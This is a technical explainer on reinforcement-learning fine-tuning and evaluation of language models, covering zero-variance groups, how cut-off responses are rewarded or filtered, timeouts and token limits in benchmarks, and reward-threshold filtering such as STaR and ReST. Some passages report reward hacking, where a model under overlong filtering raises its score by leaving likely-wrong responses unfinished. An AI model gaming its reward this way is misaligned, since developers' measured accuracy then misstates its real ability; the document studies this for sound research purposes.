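Replacing dynamic sampling with a prediction cut DAPO's computation by 41% and slightly raised the average score. The comparison doesn't include DAPO with neither filter, so it doesn't show how much either one contributed. With a 7-billion-parameter model on the same training data, DEPO scored only 0.3 points above GRPO.

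Zhao and colleagues found that generating responses took 192 seconds per step with DAPO, compared with 104 with GRPO. This seems to conflict with *DAPO*, which reports that dynamic sampling had no significant effect on total training time. *DAPO* explains that the model needed fewer steps, and that the few longest responses take up most of the generation time anyway. Zhao and colleagues ran every method for the same number of steps, so their comparison could not show whether DAPO needs fewer.

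Unlike dynamic sampling, DEPO changes the weights of the prompts. If it correctly predicts that a prompt has a pass rate of 0.1, it never samples that prompt, even though the prompt would produce a mixed group 57% of the time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some discarded prompts would have given useful groups. They chose a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for the predicted pass rate as a rule of thumb because the predictions are noisy.

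Discarded groups also contain information about difficulty. If a model fails all eight attempts at a problem in two successive groups, the measured pass rate is 0 each time, but the second group is further evidence that the problem is too hard. Duncun and colleagues record this by keeping a running count of successes and failures for each prompt, starting from half of each. The estimated pass rate is then 0.5/9 = 0.056 after eight failures and 0.5/17 = 0.029 after sixteen. Their method favours prompts with estimates close to those of recent groups that contained both successes and failures. Zero-variance groups don't normally enter the model's update, but they affect which prompts the software samples next.

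On the mathematics benchmarks, the method scored 48.6%, compared with 46.2% for dynamic sampling, while sampling about 30% fewer responses. When Duncun and colleagues replaced the running estimate with the latest measured pass rate, the score fell to 47.4%. This suggests that the failures were informative, although the simpler version also ignored older results from mixed groups. The method changes the weights of the prompts by design and does not correct for the change.

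Some methods train on zero-variance groups directly. Yu and colleagues compare the policy with the reference model at each token and use the difference as an additional training signal. If all rewards in a group are equal, the sign of this signal depends on whether the responses were right or wrong, so all-correct and all-wrong groups can both change the model. They also describe an earlier method, RL-ZVP, which builds nonzero advantages for these groups from the policy's uncertainty at each token. They report that their own method is more accurate than GRPO, but it also treats mixed groups differently from GRPO, so the result doesn't show how much the zero-variance groups contributed.

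### Removing prompts before training

Developers can also filter prompts once, before training starts. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) did this with maze and Sudoku problems in *QuasiMoTTo*. They sampled 32 responses to each problem from the starting model and removed problems with no correct responses or more than four.

Li and colleagues chose this range to suit the method they were testing, which coordinates the random numbers used to sample a group's responses so that the responses differ more. Each response still has the same probability of being correct, but a group is less likely to consist entirely of failures. For a problem with a pass rate of 1/8, eight independent responses include at least one correct answer 66% of the time, and perfect coordination could raise this to 100%. Very easy or very hard problems leave less room for improvement. The method produced fewer zero-variance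 groups throughout training and reached the same accuracy in half as many steps, though this speedup might be smaller on unfiltered problems.

An offline filter uses estimated pass rates, which contain sampling error. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time has a 19% chance (0.95³² = 0.19) of producing no correct response in 32 attempts and being removed as too hard. A problem with a true pass rate of 20%, well above the limit of 1/8, still has a 20% chance of staying in the data. The true pass rates of the remaining problems therefore taper off more gradually than the measured ones, which stop sharply at 1/8.

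The estimates also become outdated as the model learns. Zhao and colleagues criticize pipelines that refresh their filters only occasionally for this reason, and the criticism applies more strongly to a filter that runs only once. Problems that the starting model never solved stay out of training even if the model could later solve some of them. The problems that passed the filter become easier for the model and eventually produce all-correct groups, so a pipeline with an offline filter may still need dynamic sampling later in the run.

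## How does training score a response that was cut off?

Some responses in a training batch reach the token limit before the model has given an answer, and the trainer can't know whether the finished version would have been right. As *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) points out, the reasoning up to that point may have been perfectly good. The trainer still has to give the response a reward or do without one, and there are four common treatments:

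| Treatment | What the trainer does | Effect on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Score it as wrong | Gives the reward for a wrong answer | Imputes (fills in) the missing value |
| Penalty for a missing end token | Gives a fixed reward, such as −0.5 | Imputes a value the developer chose |
| Overlong filtering | Leaves the response out of the loss | Truncates the training data |
| Soft overlong punishment | Lowers the reward gradually as a response nears the limit | Reshapes the reward, but still imputes a value at the limit |

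Scoring a cut-off response as wrong is accurate if the same length limit will apply when people use the model, because an unfinished answer is worthless to them. But developers often set a shorter limit in training to save computation, and then the low reward is only a guess that the full response would have been wrong.

### Giving the response a value

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a wrong or cut-off response earns 0. Then

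average reward = share of responses that finish × accuracy of the finished responses

When cut-off responses score zero, a model can raise its average reward by finishing more often as well as by answering better. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with a limit of 8K tokens. At the start, about 40% of responses hit that limit. Over the first 100 steps, the average reward rose while the accuracy of finished responses fell sharply, so the model was mainly learning to finish. For example, if the share of responses that finished rose from 60% to 90% while their accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.50, the average reward would rise from 0.36 to 0.45. Accuracy may have fallen partly because more attempts at hard problems now reached an answer.

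The short limit did no lasting harm. Given 32K tokens on AIME 2024, the model was about as accurate after this stage as before it, but used about 5,400 tokens per response instead of 12,500. When later stages raised the limit, its responses grew longer again and its accuracy improved. *PAEC* (2026) reports a similar adaptation to a 3,072-token limit. About a tenth of responses hit that limit at first, and the share fell during training.

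*TRiMS* (Bian, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this pressure deliberately to shorten reasoning. It sets the limit at 2,048 tokens if any response in the group solves the problem within that length, and at 4,096 otherwise. A correct answer of 3,000 tokens therefore gets no reward if another response solved the problem in 2,000. On average across five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used 83.5% fewer tokens and was slightly more accurate. A 7-billion-parameter model cut its token use by about as much, though its AIME 2024 score fell from 51.7 to 49.6.

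Such short limits make correct answers rare, which causes problems in GRPO. If only one of 16 responses is correct, GRPO divides by the group's small standard deviation and gives that response an advantage of almost 4. Bian and colleagues instead divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which halved the largest advantages. In the run with ordinary GRPO scaling, reward dropped sharply near step 280.

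A fixed penalty for a missing end token can have opposite effects depending on the reward for a wrong answer. OpenRLHF's example penalty is −0.5. If a wrong answer gets 0, a model that is running out of tokens does better to guess than to be cut off. If a wrong answer gets −1, as in *DAPO*, a model that can't solve the problem does better to ramble until it reaches the limit.

Reward models make it harder to choose the right score for a cut-off response because their scores have no fixed zero. Average scores varied so much between Huang and colleagues' reward models that, with some random seeds, an unfinished summary assigned −0.5 could outscore the average finished one.

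### Leaving the response out

Overlong filtering avoids the guess by giving cut-off responses no direct influence on the update. In GRPO, the result also depends on whether the filter acts before or after the calculation of the group's mean and standard deviation. Take a group of eight with three correct answers, two wrong answers and three cut-off responses. The advantages are:

| Treatment | Correct | Wrong | Cut off |
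|---|---|---|---|
| Score cut-off responses as wrong | 1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Filter after calculating the mean | 1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Filter before calculating the mean | 0.82 | −1.22 | 0 |

Filtering out cut-off responses before calculating the group's statistics is truncation in the full statistical sense, because those responses then have no effect on training. Filtering them out afterwards combines truncation with imputation, because the trainer still assigns them a reward when calculating the statistics. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) filters afterwards when training research agents, which can run out of either tokens or turns.

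Filtering out unfinished responses before the calculation changes the objective to accuracy among finished responses, regardless of how many finish. Suppose one policy finishes 60% of its responses and gets half of those right, while another finishes 40% and gets 70% of those right. The first solves 30% of problems and the second 28%, but the second scores higher under the filtered objective. A model can also raise its score by not finishing responses that would have been wrong.

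The Skywork team compared three treatments of cut-off responses with an 8K-token limit: scoring them as wrong, filtering them out before the calculation, and filtering them out afterwards. With filtering before the calculation, finished responses became more accurate, but the cut-off rate rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell. The team called this a form of reward hacking. Filtering afterwards gave results in between. When they tested the models with 32K tokens, all three were equally accurate, so they scored cut-off responses as wrong in their final recipe.

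### Whether filtering helps

The best-known result in favour of filtering comes from *DAPO*, where adding it to plain GRPO raised the AIME 2024 score from 30 to 36. Later experiments suggest that the benefit depends on the length limit.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained on mathematics in four stages with rising limits. In each stage, the team trained the same starting model with and without filtering. At 8K, where about 30% of responses hit the limit at first, filtering clearly helped, contrary to the Skywork result. It helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K, the model trained without it did better on two mathematics competitions and two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark:

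| Test | Filter, 32K | No filter, 32K | Filter, 64K | No filter, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

The column headings give the limit during testing. The differences on AIME are small compared with the noise, since a single AIME 2024 score has a standard deviation of about 0.7. The gap of about three points on LiveCodeBench v6 is more convincing. The results at 64K also count against an earlier claim from the DeepCoder project that filtering helps a model use longer limits later.

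*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that filtering out cut-off responses helped 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models a lot at an 8K-token limit and much less at 20K. One explanation is that different kinds of responses hit short and long limits. Many of the responses cut off at 8K were sound reasoning that needed more room, so punishing them misled the model. At 20K, many were repeating themselves or would never have stopped, so scoring them as wrong was usually correct.

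The same study found that filtering reduced the share of repetitive text among cut-off responses, and suggested that the model had learned better when to stop. But models trained with the filter at 20K also wrote longer responses, so the share could instead have fallen because more sound responses ran over the limit.

Filtering can also remove too much. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run that stalled after Verma turned on the `mask_truncated_completions` setting. Most of the responses were long for good reasons, so the setting masked most of the batch. From the loss curve alone, the model seemed unable to learn. Verma recommends raising the length limit and logging the share of responses the filter drops. This is one practitioner's account of small-scale training, but the advice is easy to follow.

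The evidence on masking unfinished attempts is mixed for agents that work through many steps. *SWE-Master* (2026), a paper on training software engineering agents, tested advice from an earlier project, DeepSWE, to give unfinished attempts a reward of zero and mask them. The reward declined until training collapsed, although DeepSWE had reported that masking made training more stable. Training remained stable with SWE-Master's own reward design, but the comparison changed the rewards as well as the mask, so masking may not have been the only cause of the collapse.

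A cut-off response can contain finished answers. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) considers responses that work through several problems in a row. If four responses to the same three problems hit the length limit after zero, one, two and one correct answers, their rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3. GRPO can learn from these differences, but a filter that drops every cut-off response would leave nothing to learn from in this group.

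### Soft overlong punishment

*DAPO* also introduced a penalty that starts before the limit. For a response of n tokens, it is

- 0 if n is at most 16,384
- (16,384 − n) / 4,096 if n is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1 if n is above 20,480

The trainer adds this penalty to the verifier's reward of 1 or −1. At 18,432 tokens, halfway up the ramp, the penalty is −0.5, so a correct answer earns 0.5 and a wrong one −1.5. Generation stops at 20,480 tokens, so the last case, for longer responses, never arises. A cut-off response has exactly 20,480 tokens and gets −1 from the ramp. If the verifier also scores it as wrong, the total is −2.

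A histogram of these rewards has a distinctive shape. Suppose 8,500 of 10,000 responses end before the ramp, with 60% of them correct. Another 1,000 end at evenly spread points along the ramp, with 40% correct, and 500 hit the limit without an answer. The rewards are then:

| Total reward | Responses | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 5,100 | Correct, before the ramp |
| Between 0 and 1 | 400 | Correct, on the ramp |
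| Between −1 and 0 | 0 | None |
| Exactly −1 | 3,400 | Wrong, before the ramp |
| Between −2 and −1 | 600 | Wrong, on the ramp |
| Exactly −2 | 500 | Cut off |

The rewards spike at 1, −1 and −2, with low, flat stretches below 1 and below −1. The spike at −2 comes from responses that were cut off, and it doesn't measure how bad those answers would have been. The penalties also make the average reward a poor guide to accuracy. The average here is 0, which would mean 50% correct without a length penalty, but 55% of the responses are correct.

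Because GRPO compares responses within a group, the penalty discourages long answers mainly on prompts where short ones already work, which is probably what a developer would want. Suppose that six of eight responses are short and correct, one is wrong, and one is correct but has 18,432 tokens. The long correct answer gets a reward of 0.5, below the group's mean of 0.69, so its advantage is −0.28 and training makes it less likely. On a hard prompt where the other seven responses are short and wrong, the same long answer gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as it would without the penalty. The penalty reduces the difference between its reward and the others' from 2 to 1.5, but dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the change.

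In *DAPO*'s cumulative results table, adding soft overlong punishment after overlong filtering and a looser ratio clip raised the AIME 2024 score from 38 to 41. The table suggests that the filter stayed on, but the paper's final training formula has no mask for cut-off responses. If the filter did stay on, responses scored −2 still appeared in the log but did not contribute to the loss.

Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried both filtering and soft punishment at Tencent and adopted neither. They report in *UloRL* that filtering made responses grow rapidly longer, and that soft punishment did about as well as the simpler method of scoring cut-off responses as wrong. They give no figures for either comparison, and their limit of 128K tokens was far higher than *DAPO*'s.

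*Learning from Hard Prompts* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) still uses the formula, with responses of at most 4K tokens. The ramp has to shrink along with the limit. If a developer kept *DAPO*'s 4,096-token ramp at the 4K limit, the penalty would start from the first token, and a correct answer of 2,048 tokens would score only 0.5.

### Time limits in control tasks

Reinforcement learning had a version of this problem before language models. Simulated control tasks usually stop after a fixed number of steps, often just so the simulator can restart. In CartPole-v1, an agent earns 1 point per step for balancing a pole, and the episode ends when the pole falls or after 500 steps. An agent stopped by the time limit could have kept earning points, unlike one whose pole has fallen.

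The target for PPO's value function normally includes the estimated value of the next state. According to a post on the ICLR Blog Track, OpenAI's PPO code omits that estimate when an episode ends, even if the cause was the time limit. This treats future reward as zero, much like scoring a cut-off response as wrong. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each step it balances a pole, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 500 steps. Balancing the pole forever would be worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 points, but the target at step 500 is 1. The agent doesn't observe the time, so its value function has to fit both numbers to the same state. According to the post, the code should include the estimate, but the post's own version leaves it out to reproduce the original.

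*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls this a common mistake and proposes adding the estimated value of the next state when an episode ends because of the time limit. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that this correction significantly improved results, especially in Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated walking tasks where agents often reach the limit. It also notes that papers often don't document whether they apply the correction. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the correction reduced the value function's error and raised total reward by roughly 10% to 20%.

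The correction is wrong if the time limit is part of the task. In that case the rewards do stop at the limit, and the agent needs to know how much time is left. In a 2017 experiment, a hopping robot that could observe the time learned to leap forward just before the limit to gain distance.

When developers train a language model with PPO, the value function could in principle estimate the score of an unfinished response. GRPO has no value function, but developers can delay scoring an unfinished response and let the model continue it later. Du and colleagues generate responses in segments of 16K tokens. Finished responses go into training at once, and the model continues the unfinished ones in the next round, up to the full 128K. In a test with 64K-token outputs, using four segments cut the time per step from 1,240 to 601 seconds. Faster generation makes a higher length limit practical, so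 fewer responses are cut off.

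## What do token limits and timeouts do to an evaluation score?

Evaluations also stop models at token limits, and the value they give an unfinished response counts toward the published score. For each problem, let T be the number of tokens a model would need to reach a correct answer, with T infinite if it never would. If a response finishes, we know T, which is the response's length if the answer is right and infinite if it is wrong. If a response is still running at a limit of b tokens, T is censored, meaning we know only that it is greater than b.

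Scoring an unfinished response as zero treats T as infinite, so an unknown outcome is counted as a wrong answer. The resulting score is a fair measure of how many problems the model solves within b tokens, but it can be a very poor measure of how many it could solve without that limit.

### Accuracy when finished and when cut off

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, separate the effect of the limit from the quality of the answers. With r for the cut-off rate,

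accuracy = (1 − r) × accuracy when finished + r × accuracy when cut off

This is an average over two groups of responses, so it always holds. They applied it to Qwen3-8B, an open model with a thinking mode, which writes out its reasoning before the answer, and a non-thinking mode, which skips that stage. The test was GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. In thinking mode with a limit of 512 tokens, 62.6% of responses hit the limit. The model got 99.0% of the finished responses right and 31.8% of the cut-off ones:

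0.374 × 0.990 + 0.626 × 0.318 = 0.569

A cut-off response can score because the software searches the text for a final answer and, if it finds none, takes the last number. Other rules would give the same responses very different scores:

| Treatment of cut-off responses | Accuracy at 512 tokens |
|---|---|
| Count all of them as wrong | 37.0% |
| Accept any correct answer found in the text | 56.9% |
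| Exclude them | 99.0% |

None of these figures is close to what the model can do with a larger token limit. Thinking mode matched non-thinking mode at 2,048 tokens, which puts it at roughly 93%. Excluding unfinished responses gives too high a figure because problems with short solutions finish first and tend to be easy.

Non-thinking mode scored 93.1% with the 512-token limit, using 152 tokens on average. Someone who compared the two modes at this limit might conclude that reasoning makes the model worse at arithmetic. The decomposition gives the cut-off rate at which the modes would tie:

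r = (0.990 − 0.931) / (0.990 − 0.318) = 0.088

Thinking mode would therefore match non-thinking mode if about 9% of its responses hit the limit instead of 63%. This assumes that the two accuracies stay the same as the limit rises, which is only roughly true. Nie and colleagues tested such estimates on 20 random pilot samples of 50 problems each. The estimates of accuracy at different limits had a typical error of 3.5 percentage points.

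A token limit can also change how models rank. At 512 tokens in thinking mode, Qwen3-8B scored 56.9%, while Qwen3.5-27B scored 18.4% because only 0.7% of its responses finished. In non-thinking mode, the larger model led 95.5% to 93.1%. Nie and colleagues interpret this as a penalty that grows with model size, but the smaller model is also from an earlier generation. Qwen3.5-9B, the third model they tested, scored 15.5%, slightly below the 27B model of the same generation. The newer models may write longer chains of reasoning regardless of size.

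Models also differ in how well they perform with fewer tokens than they usually use. Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*, measured how many tokens each of four models used without a limit, then allowed it only 10% to 70% of that number. With 30% of their usual tokens, Grok 4.1 still scored 80–90% on AIME problems and GPT-5.1 scored 10–27%, depending on the required reasoning format. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% with half of its usual tokens for reasoning, but 53% when told to answer without any reasoning.

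Su and colleagues suggest that an unfinished chain of reasoning misleads the model. Running out of tokens before stating an answer would produce the same result, and we can't tell from their scores which happened. The scores are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests a test of only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. The difference between Grok and GPT-5.1 is too large to be explained by chance. The cause is unknown, but the limit may not have covered all of Grok's internal reasoning.

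### Raising the limit

The most direct way to find out whether a limit affects a score is to raise it and run the test again. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, did this with Qwen3-8B on the same 1,319 GSM8K problems, apparently in non-thinking mode. The model, prompts and scoring rule stayed the same throughout:

| Limit (tokens) | Cut-off rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
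| 64 | 100.0% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

With a 256-token limit, only 40.8% of the responses finished, yet 51.55% were scored as correct. Even if every finished response was correct, at least 10.75 percentage points must have come from cut-off responses. Many of these had presumably reached the answer before they were cut off. The cut-off rate can therefore overstate how many correct answers are lost to a token limit.

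The last increase in the limit, from 512 to 1,024 tokens, added 1.14 points. About 37 more responses finished, but the number of correct answers rose by only about 15. Either the longest responses were right less often than the rest, or some had already been scored as correct when they were cut off. Either way, assuming the cut-off responses would have matched the 92% average would have overestimated the gain.

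The same token limit can affect the same model's score on the same test differently in different experiments. With a limit of 256 tokens in non-thinking mode, 88.8% of responses finished and accuracy was 87.5% in the experiment by Nie and colleagues, while in Verma's experiment 40.8% finished and accuracy was 51.55%. A likely reason is a difference in the prompts, since asking for detailed steps leads to longer responses. In thinking mode, almost every response hit the 256-token limit in both experiments, but accuracy was 18.0% in the experiment by Nie and colleagues and 8.4% in Verma's. Different rules for finding an answer in unfinished text probably account for much of that gap.

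Verma recommends raising the limit on a separate sample of problems until the cut-off rate is near zero and the score has stopped rising. The right limit depends on the difficulty of the test. Nie and colleagues found that on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, thinking mode scored 54.8% with 2,048 tokens and 71.0% with 4,096. A limit that suits GSM8K would have lowered the score by at least 16 points. At much higher limits the gains can be small, as they were for NVIDIA's mathematics model between 32K and 64K tokens.

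If a higher limit costs too much, an evaluation can reserve some tokens for the answer. Nie and colleagues pass unfinished reasoning to a second call, which has its own token budget and only writes the answer. With 4,096 tokens for reasoning, their method raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.0% to 74.0%. The method also begins with an attempt in non-thinking mode, so the separate answer budget may not account for the whole gain.

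### Conventions for unfinished runs

Benchmarks differ in how they score runs that still hit a limit. *InclusionMed* counts timeouts as failures and keeps them in the denominator. One of its five component benchmarks has 22 computational tasks in medical research, each run once, usually with a time limit of 7,200 seconds. A timeout on a task that would have earned full marks lowers a model's score on that benchmark by 100/22 = 4.5 points. The benchmark makes up 20% of the overall index, so the model's index score falls by 0.9 points. The leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, is only 0.2 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, so a single timeout could decide which comes first.

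*LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) excludes cut-off responses instead. The benchmark tests whether models correctly open and close code blocks in Markdown, a common way of formatting text. A response that stops in the middle of a code block leaves the block open, which the benchmark counts as an error. There is a good reason to exclude such responses, because counting them as failures would blame the model for an error that the limit caused.

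Excluding responses that hit the token limit affected some models more than others. The limit was 7,168 tokens, the most that the model with the shortest context window could accommodate. Out of 4,179 responses per model, the exclusion removed none from GPT-4o, one from Claude Sonnet 4 and 503 (12%) from Gemini-2.5-Flash. Lee and Kang left a tenth model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, out of the main comparison because 19.2% of its responses hit the limit.

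The exclusions also change the mix of prompts. In the main experiment, Gemini-2.5-Flash lost 26.1% of its responses about the programming language Go and 2.2% of those about shell scripts. This has little effect on the average here because most languages were about equally difficult. Weighting each language's pass rate, pooled over the nine models, by the share of responses that Gemini kept changes the average by only about 0.1 points. The larger uncertainty is how the missing responses would have scored. They are the longest, so they probably contain more code blocks that could be wrong.

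A small example shows how counting failures and excluding them can rank models differently. Suppose two models each attempt 100 problems:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off responses | 2 | 20 |
| Finished and correct | 80 | 72 |
| Score if cut-off responses count as wrong | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| Score if they are excluded | 81.6% | 90.0% |

Model A is ahead under the first rule and model B under the second. With unlimited tokens, B would certainly be ahead if it solved at least 11 of its 20 unfinished problems, and A would certainly be ahead if B solved 7 or fewer. The recorded results don't include how many B would have solved.

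*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) defines an unfinished run more strictly. It gives AI agents 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds to build a prediction model from a table of data and submit its predictions. If an agent runs over by more than a small margin, the run counts as a timeout even if a submission file exists. The software could still measure the outcome by scoring that file. An agent that saves a good first version after 60 seconds and keeps improving it past that margin gets nothing, while one that saves the same file and stops gets full credit. Scoring the last file saved before the deadline would give both agents the same score.

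The main score is the median of the first five successful runs, so it excludes timeouts. An agent that times out half the time needs about ten runs to collect five successes, but it gets the same median as an agent with the same successful scores and no timeouts. If timeouts counted as zero, the median of the first agent's first five runs would often be zero. Pinchuk reports success rates separately and plots them alongside performance, but the leaderboard alone does not show this difference.

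Reporting both accuracy and the answer rate avoids having to choose one convention. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) gives an answer rate beside every accuracy, and its grading software separates responses it could not interpret from wrong answers. If missing answers count as wrong, dividing the accuracy by the answer rate gives the accuracy among answered problems. In the example above, model B has an accuracy of 72% and an answer rate of 80%, so its accuracy among answered problems is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90, or 90%.

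### When the convention matters

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, estimate a model's ability from prompts that it passes about half of the time. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, covers refusing harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, following instructions and resisting pressure to agree with the user. To check whether cut-off responses could distort a result, they multiply the cut-off rate by the gap between the pass rates of finished and cut-off responses, and flag the result if the product is 0.04 or more. The product was below 0.04 in 35 of 36 cases.

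The decomposition explains what this product measures. Write F for the accuracy when finished and C for the accuracy when cut off. Then

accuracy = (1 − r)F + rC = F − r(F − C)

so r(F − C) is exactly the amount by which the score would rise if the evaluation excluded its cut-off responses. For Qwen3-8B in thinking mode at 512 tokens, it is 0.626 × (0.990 − 0.318) = 0.42, more than ten times the threshold. In Verma's run at 512 tokens, the cut-off rate was 3.0%, so the product could not exceed 0.03 whatever the gap. If an evaluation counts every cut-off response as wrong, C is zero and the product is rF. A model that gets 90% of its finished responses right then reaches the threshold at a cut-off rate of 4.4%.

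Two models can switch rank even when both have products below 0.04. If one has a product of 0.03 and the other 0, excluding cut-off responses would raise the first model's score by 3 points relative to the second's, which would reverse the ranking if the second model led by less than 3 points.

The check also compares two ways of scoring the same responses, so it cannot show how a higher limit would change the score. Suppose that 30% of responses hit the limit and that both groups have an accuracy of 0.6. The product is zero, and excluding the cut-off responses doesn't change the score. But if 90% of the cut-off responses would have been right with more tokens, the score with a higher limit would be 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69. How likely this is depends on the task. A refusal is usually clear from the first sentence, so a judge can often assess a cut-off response to a harmful request. But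 a model cannot follow an instruction to end with a particular phrase if its response is cut off before the end.

### Programs and agents that run out of time

Graders for programming tasks usually run the model's program on a set of tests and stop it after a fixed number of seconds. The limit keeps a program with an endless loop from blocking the evaluation, but it also stops correct programs that are slow. Suppose a task is to find duplicates in a list of 100,000 entries. A program that compares every pair needs about 5 billion comparisons, while one that sorts the list first needs fewer than 2 million. Both give the right answer, but the first might take minutes and the second less than a second.

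If the task states a time limit, as in programming competitions, a slow program should fail because efficiency is part of the problem. But if the developers set the limit only to catch endless loops, a timeout may not show whether the program works. They can distinguish timeouts from wrong outputs if the grader records them separately instead of returning only 0 or 1.

Time limits in seconds also make the score depend on the hardware. A program that takes 7 seconds on one machine takes 10.5 seconds on a machine that is 1.5 times slower, and so fails a 10-second limit. Running many programs in parallel can also cause timeouts, because they compete for the processor. The risk of failure grows with the number of tests a program must pass. If a correct program has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the limit on each of 20 tests, it fails the task with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18. Setting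 the limit as a multiple of a reference solution's running time on the same machine would remove much of the dependence on hardware.

For agents, the time limit usually covers the model's own generation as well as the programs it runs. The shortest budget in *TML-bench* is 240 seconds, which lets an agent write at most 12,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second, or 36,000 at 150. Time spent training its prediction model reduces both figures. The score therefore depends partly on the speed of the provider's servers. Pinchuk used one provider for all ten models, which makes the comparison fairer, but models on the same servers can still differ in speed.

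Retry rules can treat some technical problems more leniently than others. On the research tasks with a 7,200-second limit, *InclusionMed* allows up to three retries after connection failures or errors from the model's provider, but scores a run that exceeds the time limit as a failure. A run can therefore fail because the server responded slowly, even though it could have been retried if the server had refused the request.

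More time does not always lead to a better score. Pinchuk tracked ten models in four competitions as the time budget rose from 240 to 600 to 1,200 seconds. In 17 of the 40 cases, the median score fell at least once. Each median came from only five runs, so chance could explain many of the falls. The agents also received different instructions at each budget, and those for 1,200 seconds focused on XGBoost, a method for building prediction models. A change in score may therefore have come from either the time or the instructions.

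## What happens to training data when only high-reward samples are kept?

Developers can also train on rewards without calculating advantages, by using reward-threshold filtering. They sample several responses to each prompt, score them, fine-tune the model on those above a set value, and repeat the process with the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuning is ordinary supervised learning, which raises the probability of every token in the kept responses. The filter truncates the training data by removing every response that fails, and a response that barely passes usually counts as much as an excellent one.

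### From STaR to current pipelines

In *STaR*, an early example of this filtering for language models, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a 6-billion-parameter model write a short explanation before each answer, and kept only the explanations that led to the right answer. In each round, they fine-tuned the original model on the new collection. This loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems, because failed attempts add nothing to the data. They therefore gave the model the correct answer to each problem it had failed, asked for an explanation, and trained on the result as if the model had not seen the answer.

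*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) sampled up to 32 responses per prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). It sampled 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, discarded the wrong ones, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this last step reduced the number of correct solutions per problem from 53.3 to 5.25.

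In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) generated a large set of machine translations and scored them from 0 to 1. They filtered this set several times, raising the threshold each time and fine-tuning the model on the translations that passed. With all five thresholds, a translation that scored 0.97 would pass four filters and one that scored 0.75 would pass only the first. Generating the translations took the most compute, so reusing the same set was more efficient.

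| Method | What it kept | Did the threshold rise? |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | Explanations that led to the right answer | No |
| RAFT | The best of K responses to each prompt | It had no fixed threshold |
| RFT | Distinct correct solutions | No, it ran one round |
| ReST | Translations that scored above the threshold | Yes, through 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 |

Raising the reward threshold in steps is useful only when scores can take more than two values. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) adapted ReST to mathematics and programming in *Beyond Human Data*. They point out that because their reward was either 0 or 1, every threshold between those values selects the same responses.

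Several recent pipelines filter on correctness. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) says rejection fine-tuning is widely used for mathematics and describes a version in which a stronger model, such as GPT-4, writes the solutions. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) trains a model on its own solutions, keeping those that are correct, finished and of an allowed length. This truncates the distribution of lengths as well as rewards. *ReST-RL* (2025) combines filtering with reinforcement learning. It keeps the beginnings of selected responses, has the model write new endings, and trains on the rewards those endings receive.

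### A fixed threshold and the best of n

Gulcehre and colleagues write the filtered distribution as a formula. With τ for the threshold, it is proportional to

(share of original data × its density + share of model samples × their density) if the score is above τ, and 0 otherwise

As with any truncation, the histogram has an edge at the threshold but no spike. With right-or-wrong rewards, every kept response has a score of 1, so the histogram shows no edge.

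Keeping only the best response to each prompt gives the kept scores a smooth lower tail instead of a sharp cutoff. Suppose scores follow a standard normal distribution for every prompt. A threshold of 1.15 keeps the top 12.5% of samples, with an average score of 1.65. Keeping the best of eight responses also keeps 12.5% of samples, but their average score is 1.42. About a third of these scores fall below 1.15, because all eight responses score below it with probability 0.875⁸ ≈ 0.34.

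The fixed threshold selects higher scores here because all prompts have the same score distribution. In practice, a single threshold can leave some difficult inputs with no training data. Gulcehre and colleagues instead tried keeping a top percentage of the translations of each sentence. The results were similar to those with a single threshold, and raising the cutoff beyond the 90th percentile added little. Under this method, each sentence has its own cutoff score, so the pooled scores have no single sharp cutoff.

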